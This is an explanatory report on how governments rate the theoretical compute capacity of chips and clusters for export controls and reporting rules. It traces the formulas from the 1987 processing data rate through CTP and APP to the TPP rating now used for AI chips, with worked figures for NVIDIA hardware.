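# Defining theoretical compute capacity thresholds for AI chips and clusters

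## What theoretical compute capacity measures

Theoretical compute capacity is the largest number of arithmetic operations per second that a chip, or a group of chips working together, could perform if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Anyone with the right specifications can calculate it without running the hardware. Governments use the figure to decide which AI chips need an export licence, and the United States has also used it to decide which computing sites' owners had to report to the government.

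Rules that set compute thresholds must classify hardware before anyone uses it. An exporter, for example, must know whether a shipment of chips needs a licence before it leaves. A chip that can train a language model can also simulate the airflow over a wing. A buyer can promise to use it only for the simulation, but the buyers who worry regulators most have a reason to lie. Theoretical compute capacity is calculated from the chip's specifications, so it does not depend on the buyer's promise.

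In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, does this work. Its Commerce Control List sets out the goods, software and technology that may need a licence, and entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) attributes that entry to the concern that AI models trained on such chips could help China design and use advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

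Export controls mostly set thresholds for the theoretical speed of individual chips, while reporting rules set them for clusters, which are sets of machines networked so that they can work on one task. The chipmaker calculates one rating for each product, and every unit sold has that rating. For a cluster, somebody has to add up the speeds of the chips, and the total changes whenever the owner installs more. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second.

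### Counting operations

An operation here is one addition or one multiplication. Nearly all the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication, which involves repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total (a matrix is a grid of numbers). Engineers call this pair of operations a multiply-accumulate. The hardware performs it in a single step, but by convention it counts as two operations. Counting it as one would halve the chip's reported speed.

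Operations per second (op/s) measure speed, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an NVIDIA chip that peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A cluster at the executive order's limit would perform the same number in about two seconds. The two quantities are easy to confuse because FLOP usually stands for a number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers in a form like scientific notation), and FLOPS or FLOP/s for a rate.

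The two thresholds in the executive order also differed legally. The training compute threshold of 10^26 operations applied to models. As Heim and Koessler point out, the cluster limit concerned the mere possession of computing infrastructure, which an owner can use to train a model or run an existing one.

A chip's speed also depends on the bit length, the number of bits that each number takes up. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. NVIDIA's H100, the usual baseline for comparisons in this field, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, added a 4-bit format. The current US chip rating, total processing performance, accounts for these differences by multiplying speed by bit length.

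Most of that speed comes from special circuits for matrix arithmetic, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. An ordinary arithmetic unit works on one pair of numbers at a time, while a tensor core multiplies small blocks of two matrices and adds the result to a third in a single instruction. Each of the H100's processor blocks can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores, against 256 32-bit operations on its general-purpose units. A peak figure for AI work therefore counts only the matrix circuits. This omits little, because matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

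### From chip to cluster

Data centers pack chips into servers, servers into racks (the cabinets that hold them) and racks into clusters. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 describes a server with eight chips and a standard unit of 32 such servers, which has 256 chips in total. Some newer systems join 72 chips in a single rack.

A cluster's theoretical speed is the sum of its chips' theoretical speeds. Eight H100s come to about 7.9 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and 256 of them to about 2.5 × 10^17. NVIDIA advertises the 256-chip unit at 10^18, or one exaflop, which is four times as much. One doubling comes from quoting the 8-bit speed, and the other from quoting the sparse speed, which the chip reaches when it can skip values set to zero. The advertised number is correct, but under a different definition. Researchers have to convert such numbers to get the speed they need. *Format-Aware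 Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, divides the advertised speed of a 72-chip system by 72 and then by two to get one chip's dense 16-bit speed, meaning its speed when it processes every value.

### The formula for peak speed

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by NVIDIA engineers, set out the calculation:

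peak speed = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

For the H100 the convenient unit to count is the processor block (NVIDIA's name is "streaming multiprocessor"). The most powerful version of the chip has 132 of them, with four tensor cores in each. A block's 4,096 dense 16-bit operations per cycle work out at 512 multiply-accumulates for each tensor core. The tensor cores run at up to 1,830 million cycles per second. So:

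132 × 4,096 × 1,830,000,000 ≈ 989.4 trillion operations per second

This agrees with the 989 trillion that NVIDIA publishes.

It is easy to get the inputs slightly wrong, though. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, but no version in the white paper has all of them active, and the plug-in card version has 114. The clock speed is even easier to get wrong. Most of the chip can run at 1,980 million cycles per second, and a reader of the specifications is likely to use that number, but the tensor cores reach at most 1,830 million in the formats that matter for AI. Using the higher clock speed gives 1,071 trillion operations per second, about 8% too much.

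No public document gives a separate tensor-core clock for the newer GB200. Pedersen and colleagues assume that it equals the general clock and get 148 × 8,192 × 2,062 million, or about 2,500 trillion. They are reassured that NVIDIA publishes the same figure. Outsiders' calculations often check the maker's number in this way, using at least one input that only the maker knows for certain.

### How much of the peak real training reaches

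No training run keeps every unit busy on every cycle. The usual measure of the shortfall is model FLOPs utilisation, the ratio of the arithmetic that training a model strictly requires to the arithmetic that the chips could have done in the same time. Training requires roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, derives the six by counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations and multiplying by three, because the step that corrects the parameters takes about twice as much computation as the step that makes a prediction. Utilisation is the number of operations required per token, multiplied by the tokens processed per second and divided by the chips' peak operations per second.

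Recent utilisation figures are low, at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the dense 16-bit peak. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. A separate review of NVIDIA's internal clusters found about 20% over two weeks, when the engineers regarded 35–50% as healthy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports utilisation for a training run on NVIDIA's B300 chips of 21% once the run had settled, and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. The handbook's rule of thumb is to aim for more than 40%, which a well-tuned run should manage.

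Part of the gap arises because the formula uses the highest clock rate, while chips slow down to stay within their power and heat limits. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock averaged about 1,350 MHz, which limits the chip to 74% of its peak even if the tensor cores never idle. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, a documentation page for its own chips, warns that a theoretical maximum at the top clock rate may be unrealistic for some workloads.

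The rest is mostly lost while chips wait for data from memory or for each other. The handbook puts communication overhead at 10–15% with 64 chips, and idle time at 15–25% when engineers split a model into four successive stages. On a 512-chip cluster, network congestion from poor job placement can slow a job by a factor of two or three.

Some of the gap between theoretical and actual performance is also accidental. Engineers in an NVIDIA robotics group noticed unusually low utilisation while training on 256 H100s. Someone had left on a debugging option that made the chips stop for a check every time they exchanged data. Switching it off raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5.

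For anyone trying to get from a cluster's rating to what it can train, these percentages matter a good deal:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s would last about 117 days at the theoretical peak and 468 days at 25% utilisation.

### Why regulators use the peak anyway

A calculated peak can be a practical basis for a rule even if a chip delivers only a quarter of its rated speed in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), which dealt with supercomputers long before AI chips existed, lists what a rating for export control needs: it must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to give a single number for a given computer. A calculated peak meets all of these requirements. It needs no test runs and can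 usually be worked out from public sales literature. The guide describes the result as a "not to exceed" value, meaning that a machine may fall well short of it but won't exceed it in the kind of arithmetic the rating covers.

Probably the strongest argument for using theoretical peak performance is that it can be calculated as soon as a chip is designed, so the maker can know before the first sale whether the chip needs a licence. Heim and Koessler argue that any metric used as a first filter should be available early and easy to measure, and they count it as an advantage when outsiders can verify it. They are writing about training compute, but their argument applies at least as well to hardware speed, since a chip's peak is known before anyone plans a training run on it.

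The peak is also the same for every user, while measured speed depends on how the chips are run. Under a rule based on measured speed, the rating of the robotics group's 256 chips would have become two and a half times as high the day after the engineers found the debugging option. An owner could also deliberately lower a rating by running the machines inefficiently.

Users' own measurements are also unreliable, even when users don't intend to deceive. One 288-chip job that Pedersen and colleagues examined reported 54% utilisation, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but hardware counters showed 26%. The training software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design by a factor of about three. Utilisation also depends on which peak speed is used as the denominator. In the 4-bit training study, it can exceed 100% because work done partly in fast 4-bit arithmetic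 is compared with the slower 16-bit peak. That choice is disclosed and reasonable, but a legal limit on "actual" speed would have to settle every such convention in advance.

Understating a peak is also hard, because makers advertise it and would have to give the government a lower figure than they give their customers. The 2006 guide requires exporters to use the highest rate theoretically possible. If a manual or brochure claims that a computer can do several operations at once, exporters must assume that it can.

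Simplicity also matters. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled AI chips in October 2022, one commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but a year later it rewrote entry 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations.

A rating calculated without test runs is less accurate. The 2006 guide acknowledges that software tuning can double the performance of some applications, and that no simple rating of this kind can account for it. Chips fall short of their peak by different proportions, so regulators can't correct for the shortfall just by setting a higher limit. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the plug-in card version of the H100 has 76% of the peak 16-bit speed of the most powerful version, but NVIDIA estimates from a set of ten applications that it delivers 65% of the performance. That error is modest for two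 versions of one chip, but it could be larger between different makers' designs.

In *Posts by Ben Sander*, a series on AMD's blog, Sander distinguishes a chip's theoretical peak from its "max-achievable" speed, the highest it sustains over a range of matrix sizes. He wrote in February 2025 that the gap between the two had widened on hardware built for machine learning, and in October 2026 he added a "typical attained" speed, for a fixed set of matrices chosen before the test. These figures are more informative for a buyer than the theoretical peak, but a regulator who used one would have to specify in detail how to measure it. AMD's method for the max-achievable speed specifies the conditions around the chip, how to choose matrix sizes and which software tools to use, and a new version of the software can change the result.

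Peak speed doesn't account for memory or networking, although both affect how much of that speed a training run can use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they accept leaving out memory and networking because they think measures of them are too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger. They would keep those measures for secondary checks.

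## Rating general-purpose computers: the formulas of 1987 to 2006

US officials were rating computers for export control long before anyone made chips for AI, and they changed the formula twice between 1987 and 2006. The 1987 regulations used the processing data rate. Composite theoretical performance (CTP) replaced it in 1991, and adjusted peak performance (APP), which still applies to computers, replaced CTP in 2006. Each formula turned a machine's specifications into a single figure for its speed. Each time, officials had difficulty deciding how much credit to give for arithmetic on short numbers and how to treat machines with many processors.

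### The processing data rate

The processing data rate measured speed in bits per second. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, explained the method in a report for the Commerce Department, at a time of disagreement about how to apply it. The exporter took an addition or multiplication instruction, formed a weighted sum of the bits in the instruction and the bits in the operand (the number it works on), and divided by the time the machine needed to execute it:

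processing data rate = weighted bits in instruction and operand ÷ execution time

The exporter did this for integer and for floating-point arithmetic and kept the higher result. A machine that could neither add nor multiply had a rating of zero.

The definitions required ratings to use the shortest operand the machine offered, with a minimum of 16 bits for integers and 30 bits for floating-point numbers. If a computer was unusually good at 64-bit arithmetic, its rating did not reflect that. As Lawrence points out, longer operands matter more in much scientific work, and using the highest rate over all operand lengths would have been more informative.

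The inputs were also open to dispute. Exporters had to use the length of the shortest instruction that could reach all of main memory and the execution time of the fastest instruction, but the regulations did not require these to be the same instruction. It was also unclear whether registers, the few storage slots inside the processor, counted as memory. The Defense Department had drafted a handbook of worked examples to settle such questions, but registers counted as memory in one example and not in another. Another calculation in the handbook was for a pipelined machine, which starts one operation before finishing the last. Lawrence found that assuming the greatest possible overlap would cut the execution time by 25%, which raises the rating by a third.

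Parallel machines were the hardest to rate. If the processors shared memory, the exporter added the fastest one's rating to 0.75 times the rating of each of the others. If they didn't, the exporter rated each processor alone, ignoring the others.

Lawrence works through an example based on limits for exports to China that the government had since revised. A computer could qualify for a licence with a rating of up to 155 million bits per second and up to 72 million bits of memory, or with a rating of up to 100 million and up to 134.5 million bits of memory. A machine with sixteen processors, each rated at 88 million bits per second and each with 8 million bits of its own memory, qualified under the second option because its rating was 88 million and its combined memory was 128 million bits. A machine with just two of those processors, sharing 80 million bits of memory, had a rating of 88 +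 0.75 × 88 = 154 million. That was above the 100 million limit, and its memory was above the 72 million bits allowed at the higher rating. So China could have bought the sixteen-processor machine but not the far weaker one with two.

Lawrence wanted new definitions and a written record of the reasons for the old ones. Without that record, an official could not work out which rule should apply to an unfamiliar design, such as one where each processor has local memory but can also read the other processors' memory.

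### Composite theoretical performance

CTP, which was in force from August 1991 to April 2006, dropped instruction lengths and counted operations. The full method appears in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, in its October 2001 version. The exporter first divided the computer into "computing elements", typically arithmetic units, and calculated a rate R for each from its execution time t in microseconds:

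R = 1 / t for floating-point addition or multiplication, whichever is faster

R = 1 / (3t) for integer addition

Integer additions thus earned a third of the credit of floating-point ones. Next came an adjustment for word length, which was CTP's term for bit length:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The unit was the MTOPS, or million theoretical operations per second, so one MTOPS meant a million 64-bit floating-point operations per second or two million 16-bit ones. The exporter repeated the calculation for every word length the hardware supported and kept the highest result, much as Lawrence had suggested.

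Because of the constant 1/3, CTP gave short operations more weight relative to their length than long ones. For example, a floating-point unit that could perform either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations per cycle scored twice as high at 16 bits (4 × 1/2 = 2) as at 64. Under a rating proportional to length, such as the current US rating for AI chips, it would score the same either way.

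The last step combined the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

TP is the theoretical performance of each element and C is a coefficient for how well the elements are connected. With shared memory, every C was 0.75, the same discount as in 1987. Elements without shared memory no longer escaped the sum, but their coefficients fell as the machine grew:

| Position of the element, from the fastest | Coefficient without shared memory |
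|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| above 256 | 0.30 |

A link slower than 20 megabytes per second scaled the coefficient down further, in proportion to the link's speed, but any of the first dozen elements that were fast enough were exempt.

For example, 256 identical elements of 100 MTOPS each add up to 25,600 MTOPS. Their CTP is 19,225 MTOPS with shared memory and 12,985 MTOPS, about half the plain sum, with fast links but no shared memory. Both figures were well over the main control level of 6,500 MTOPS in October 2001.

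The discount also applied within a processor. A unit that performed an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counted as two elements, so at 1 GHz its 64-bit rating was 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,750 MTOPS. Today's convention would count 2,000 million operations per second.

Under CTP, exporters had to add up the performance of processors joined by specially designed hardware, which closed the gap that had let the sixteen-processor machine through. They did not count computers on a local area network, and this exception became more important as ordinary networks improved.

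### What went wrong with CTP

The designers of CTP expected rapid growth in speed, and the formula worked for over a decade, but they could not fix in advance how cheap processors would compare with expensive ones. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) put most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many ordinary office machines were therefore above the 2001 control level, and the government had to keep raising its limits.

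Part of that growth was an artefact of the formula. Chipmakers had added multimedia extensions, circuits that work on several short numbers at once, to their cheap processors, and exporters had to include these in the rating. In the rule that abolished CTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) said that counting short operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two.

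CTP, by contrast, underrated vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and on many scientific problems it gets closer to its peak performance than an ordinary (scalar) processor does. The CTP formula did not account for this, so a large collection of commodity processors could have the same rating as a specially built vector machine that was far more useful for weapons research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 guide to APP adds that calculating CTP sometimes required secret details of a computer's design, and that experts could disagree about the result even with those details.

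Users could also cluster computers that were each below the limit to get something approaching a supercomputer. The Cox Committee, a congressional inquiry, had found that Chinese users were already doing this. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that commodity clusters were eroding the government's ability to restrict high-performance computing, even if it could still control large single machines.

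By 2001 three separate reviews had called for an end to MTOPS, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, but they disagreed about what should follow:

- The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, objected that the rating depended on clock speed and omitted memory access, internal data connections and other things that determine real performance.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, held that no single parameter could describe a system once computers worked in clusters and over the internet. It wanted to drop the hardware controls altogether.
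- The Defense Science Board thought that controls on software would work better than MTOPS.

Computer companies had a commercial reason to agree with the critics, since foreign competitors could sell comparable machines. In January 2001, President Clinton also supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. The modest case for MTOPS was that it was familiar, it applied to every type of computer, the government could adjust the limit, and nobody had produced a better measure.

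One proposed alternative to CTP was to count processors, but the General Accounting Office found that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor and that the count might be no more accurate than MTOPS. It would also have needed exceptions for unusually powerful processors. Another proposal, to include the bandwidth of memory and of the connections between processors, would have answered the auditors' complaint. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected all the alternatives suggested since 1999 because they raised problems of definition or required even more of the manufacturers' secret data than CTP did.

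### Adjusted peak performance

The government chose a simpler formula, APP, instead. A committee of industry and government experts developed it, and the United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 at the time) that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The members accepted APP unanimously in December 2005, and it took effect in the United States on 24 April 2006.

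For each processor, the exporter multiplies the peak number of 64-bit floating-point operations per cycle by the clock rate and by a weight, and then adds up the results:

APP = sum of (64-bit operations per cycle × clock rate × weight)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), which is a trillion weighted operations per second. Suppose a computer has 1,000 non-vector processors that each perform 16 operations per cycle at 3 GHz:

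1,000 × 16 × 3,000,000,000 = 48 trillion operations per second, or 48 teraflops

48 × 0.3 = 14.4 WT

With vector processors of the same speed, the rating would be 43.2 WT. "Processor" here means a single core, the smallest complete computing unit visible to software, so a modern chip contains many processors.

APP does not count integer arithmetic or operations on short numbers. This removed the inflation from multimedia extensions and suited the controls, which were meant to restrict scientific calculations for military research. It could also produce very low ratings for useful machines. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, a Sun server whose chip has eight integer cores sharing one floating-point unit has an APP of 0.00011 WT, about a fourteenth of the rating of a single AMD Opteron core of the same period.

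The weights are meant to adjust peak performance for how much of it a machine can actually use. BIS based them on an analysis of applications and on the Linpack benchmark, which times a computer solving a large set of linear equations. It acknowledged that existing systems varied widely in efficiency and called 0.3 a rough approximation. Two weights can't capture that variation, but they are easy to apply because the only extra fact an exporter needs is whether each processor is a vector processor. A processor qualifies if it has built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. Multimedia extensions in ordinary chips fell well short of these requirements.

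The guide's examples show how much the weight affects the rating. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 Opteron processors has a peak of about 5.3 teraflops and a rating of 1.6 WT. A Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors has about three and a half times the peak, but its rating of 16.6 WT is ten times as high.

APP counts each processor in full or not at all, with no sliding coefficients for processors that work together. Processors count in full if they share memory or if specially designed hardware connects them. Under the guide's reading of the rule, the ratings of computers on common industry-standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand are not added together, and a cluster's rating is that of its fastest node. The 14.4 WT in the example above is therefore correct only for a machine with shared memory or a special interconnect. If Ethernet linked the same processors in nodes of four, the rating would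 be 0.0576 WT. In the guide's real-world examples, an XT3 with 4,096 Opteron processors rates 6.39 WT, while an Ethernet cluster of any size, built from four-processor nodes with cores of the same speed, rates 0.00624 WT.

So APP did not solve the clustering problem that had done so much to discredit CTP, and BIS largely conceded this. The control level of 0.75 WT was set to account for the commodity clusters that China already had on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and the government concentrated on proprietary machines, whose sale it thought it could still control. Auditors had also complained that CTP left out memory and connections. APP is even further from measuring them, since it lacks CTP's term for the speed of the links.

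APP made ratings easier to calculate and check, and the guide settled in advance many disputes like those over the processing data rate. For instance, running several software threads on one processor does not raise the rating, because it only helps the processor get closer to the same peak. Spare processors that users can't access do not count. If the manufacturer can unlock extra speed for a fee, the rating is for the machine as shipped and must be recalculated after the upgrade.

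Chips with reprogrammable circuits remained hard to rate because their clock rate and floating-point ability depend on their configuration. For one such system, the guide had to rely on experience showing that each chip could perform up to 50 operations per cycle.

The government also had to convert its lower limits from MTOPS to WT, but there was no general conversion rate because the two formulas count different operations. For each old limit, BIS looked for a chip with a CTP near it, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, roughly matched Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s and became 0.00001 WT.

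### APP today and AI chips

APP is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the main control level for computers from 29 to 70 WT, a limit that has applied since 14 March 2023. BIS raised it because servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the old limit. Demand for these servers, which companies use to run databases, was growing in fields such as banking, healthcare and fraud detection. The 1997 law required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress a report before the change. That law still refers to "composite theoretical performance", which BIS had stopped using 17 years earlier.

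Chipmakers still publish APP figures. AMD (2026) lists its fastest server processor, the EPYC 9965, at 5.391 WT, about seven times the rating that the 2006 rule allowed for a whole computer without a licence. Intel also publishes APP values, on a page it last reviewed in September 2026. In November 2007, BIS introduced a separate measure for individual processors, in gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second), which Intel publishes as well. Some accounts say that another metric replaced APP in 2007, but they have probably misread this change.

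For AI chips, though, APP is close to useless. Training and running neural networks mostly involves arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the formula excludes. A chip that performed 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than an H100, but had no circuits for 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero, and so would a cluster of 100,000 of them. Adding a small 64-bit unit to the chip would make its APP positive, but the rating would reflect only that unit. Two chips with equal APP can therefore differ enormously in their value for AI, and a designer could lower a chip's APP by removing 64-bit circuits with little effect on its usefulness to AI developers.

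The 2006 guide anticipated accelerators. Its last example is a hypothetical server in which a specialised chip with 64 arithmetic engines assists an ordinary processor and contributes eight times as much to the rating as the processor does. But the guide assumed that the engines would work on 64-bit numbers, as scientific users would have wanted.

CTP would have worked better in this one respect. Under the 2001 method, the imaginary chip would rate around 400 million MTOPS, depending on how one divided it into computing elements. That is about two thousand times the licensing threshold that applied to computer exports to China from 2002. BIS had good reason to stop counting short operations in 2006, when they mostly served video and sound on cheap processors. But when it wanted to control AI chips in 2022, those operations were the ones that mattered, so it had to write a new rating that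 counted them.

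## Rating an AI chip: total processing performance

In October 2022, BIS had exporters calculate a new rating by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, and set a limit of 4,800. After commenters pointed out that there were several ways to do the calculation, BIS rewrote the definition in October 2023 but kept the multiplication and the limit. It called the result total processing performance (TPP), and US export rules still used it in late 2026.

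### The October 2022 test

Under the first version of entry 3A090, BIS required a licence to send a chip to China if this score was 4,800 or more:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point ones. The entry covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, a condition that BIS dropped a year later.

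The term "operation" was too vague. The notes to the entry counted integer and floating-point arithmetic, but also "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations". One commenter thought this could cover any kind of data processing. Another said the industry had no consistent definition of an operation and the rule did not supply one.

Bit length was also ambiguous. Exporters had to use the bit length of the longest input or output, but a tensor core on NVIDIA's A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers and can add the products to a 32-bit running total. Read literally, the rule made this a 32-bit operation, which would double the chip's score from 4,992 to 9,984. BIS's example of 300 trillion operations "at 16 bits" suggests that it intended the lower figure.

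BIS also tried to cover unusual designs, such as chips with artificial neurons built into their circuits. Each time a neuron updated its output from N inputs, exporters had to count 2N − 1 operations. That is correct for a neuron that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, which takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions. But under the same note, exporters also had to count every adjustable weight as an input, so the formula seems to give 2 × 8 − 1 = 15 operations for a neuron with four inputs and four weights, which performs only seven. For analog circuits, which have no bit length, exporters multiplied the speed by 8.

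### The TPP formula

For the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security worked out a narrower definition with a technical advisory committee:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The A100 can perform 156 trillion of them on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

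Total processing performance counts only multiply-accumulates, each as two operations. The speed on the maker's datasheet is normally already 2 × MacTOPS, so an exporter who starts from that figure must not double it again.

The bit length is now the length of the longest input to the multiplication, and the length of the running total no longer matters. If a chip multiplies 4-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers, the bit length is 16. If the chip supports several formats that give different results, the exporter uses the highest result.

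The speed is the theoretical maximum for dense matrices, so a faster sparse mode does not count. As in the 2006 rules for computers, exporters must assume that the maximum is the highest figure the maker claims. The 2022 notes referred to claims "in a manual or brochure", which was misprinted in 2023 as "in annual or brochure". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the whole entry with the same misprint and the same calculation.

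The reworded entry still covers programmable chips, but its notes give no method for finding their peak performance. One commenter had pointed out that a programmable chip cannot calculate until somebody configures its circuits, and had asked for a practical manual. BIS considered writing a practitioner's guide, as it had for APP, but decided to simplify the entry instead.

The 2023 entry may no longer cover analog chips. It applies to chips with "digital processing units", and BIS removed the special rule for analog circuits. A purely analog AI chip would probably get no rating under this text, even though it could do the same work as a digital one.

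### Why the rating multiplies by bit length

A chip's internal connections can carry only so many bits to its arithmetic units in each clock cycle. If each number is half as long, twice as many fit. Designers therefore often build tensor cores that double their speed whenever the bit length halves. The A100 follows this pattern exactly from 16 bits down to 4:

| A100 number format | Dense speed, trillion op/s | Speed × bit length |
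|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 4,992 |
| 4-bit integer | 1,248 | 4,992 |

Without multiplying speed by bit length, the A100 would have four different ratings, the highest 64 times the lowest. BIS would have needed a separate limit for each format, or a chip could have crossed a single limit just by supporting shorter numbers. With the multiplication, a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bit length keeps the same score, whereas under CTP its score would have risen.

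BIS left bit length out of a much lower limit in entry 3A991.p, which covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second or more. In 2022, this entry mattered mainly for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea. A chip that performs 5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 10 trillion at 8 bits exceeds that limit only because of its 8-bit mode, even though its TPP is 80 in both modes.

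### Four chips and the 4,800 line

These ratings use the dense 16-bit speeds that NVIDIA publishes:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed, trillion op/s | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 330.3 | 5,285 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 |

BIS probably chose 4,800 to catch the A100, which was NVIDIA's leading data-center chip until the H100 replaced it. The A100 exceeds that limit by only 4%. It has 108 active processor blocks, and a version with 103 at the same clock speed would have rated about 4,760. Because the limit is a strict cutoff, a chipmaker can get below it with a change this small.

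NVIDIA made the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS tightened the rules in 2023. Its TPP is 2,368, less than half the A100's. That is also just under the 2,400 threshold BIS had introduced for a second, lower tier of controls, which applies to chips with a high enough performance density (TPP divided by chip area).

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers, yet it has a higher TPP than the A100. It has 128 processor blocks, each of which can perform 1,024 dense 16-bit operations per cycle, at 2,520 million cycles per second:

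128 × 1,024 × 2,520,000,000 ≈ 330.3 trillion operations per second

330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

The card reaches this 16-bit speed only when it also keeps the running total in 16 bits. With a 32-bit total, which is more usual in training because it loses less precision, the speed halves and the product is about 2,640. The A100 doesn't slow down with a 32-bit total, so it is faster at the arithmetic that training mostly needs. TPP doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the length of the running total. Even if TPP counted it, the card would still be above the threshold, because its 8-bit integer speed of 660.6 trillion operations per second also gives 5,285.

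In December 2023 NVIDIA launched a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 114 active blocks. At the same clock speed its rating is about 4,707, 2% below the limit of 4,800. Raising the clock speed from 2,520 to 2,570 million cycles per second would bring it to the limit. Makers of graphics cards often advertise versions with slightly higher clock speeds than NVIDIA's own, so the rule about using the maker's highest claim can determine whether a card needs a licence.

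### Which products count as data-center chips

Gaming cards also raised the question of whether BIS should control them at all. Fast graphics cards perform the same matrix arithmetic as AI chips, and they get faster with every generation. In 2023 BIS added a note so that its expanded controls would not catch more and more chips meant for other uses. The treatment of a chip now depends on its TPP and on whether it is "designed or marketed" for data centers:

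- Below 4,800, a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centers is outside 3A090, whatever its performance density.
- At 4,800 or more, such a chip is inside 3A090, but BIS created a licence exception for it, called Notified Advanced Computing.
- A data-center chip has no exclusion. At 4,800 or more it cannot use the exception either.

The law firm Baker McKenzie gives certain high-end gaming chips as an example of what the note excludes. NVIDIA's RTX 4080 is probably one of them. It has a TPP of about 3,120, and its chip is small enough that its performance density would put it in the top tier of controls if NVIDIA sold it for data centers. The RTX 4090's TPP is too high for the exclusion, so it needs the exception.

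To use the exception for China, an exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notification, and they can refuse. The exception does not cover military users.

The data-center test brings back some of the uncertainty that a theoretical rating was meant to avoid. Whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers depends on the maker's intentions and sales material, and the notes do not define the phrase. NVIDIA's L40S, a data-center card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 and has a TPP of about 5,860. The two cards' ratings differ by about a tenth, but only the gaming card can use the exception. Buyers can also put gaming cards in servers, however the cards are marketed. BIS seems to have known that the test was crude, since it asked for comments on how to refine it. Controlling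 every chip above a certain density instead would have required licences for a lot of ordinary gaming hardware.

The test is even harder to apply for a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. A foundry knows the chip's size and manufacturing process, but it may have to rely on the customer for the chip's speed and intended market, and a customer trying to evade the controls could lie about both. In January 2025 BIS therefore introduced a rule that foundries and packaging companies exporting an advanced logic chip must presume it is a data-center chip in the top tier unless they have specific grounds not to.

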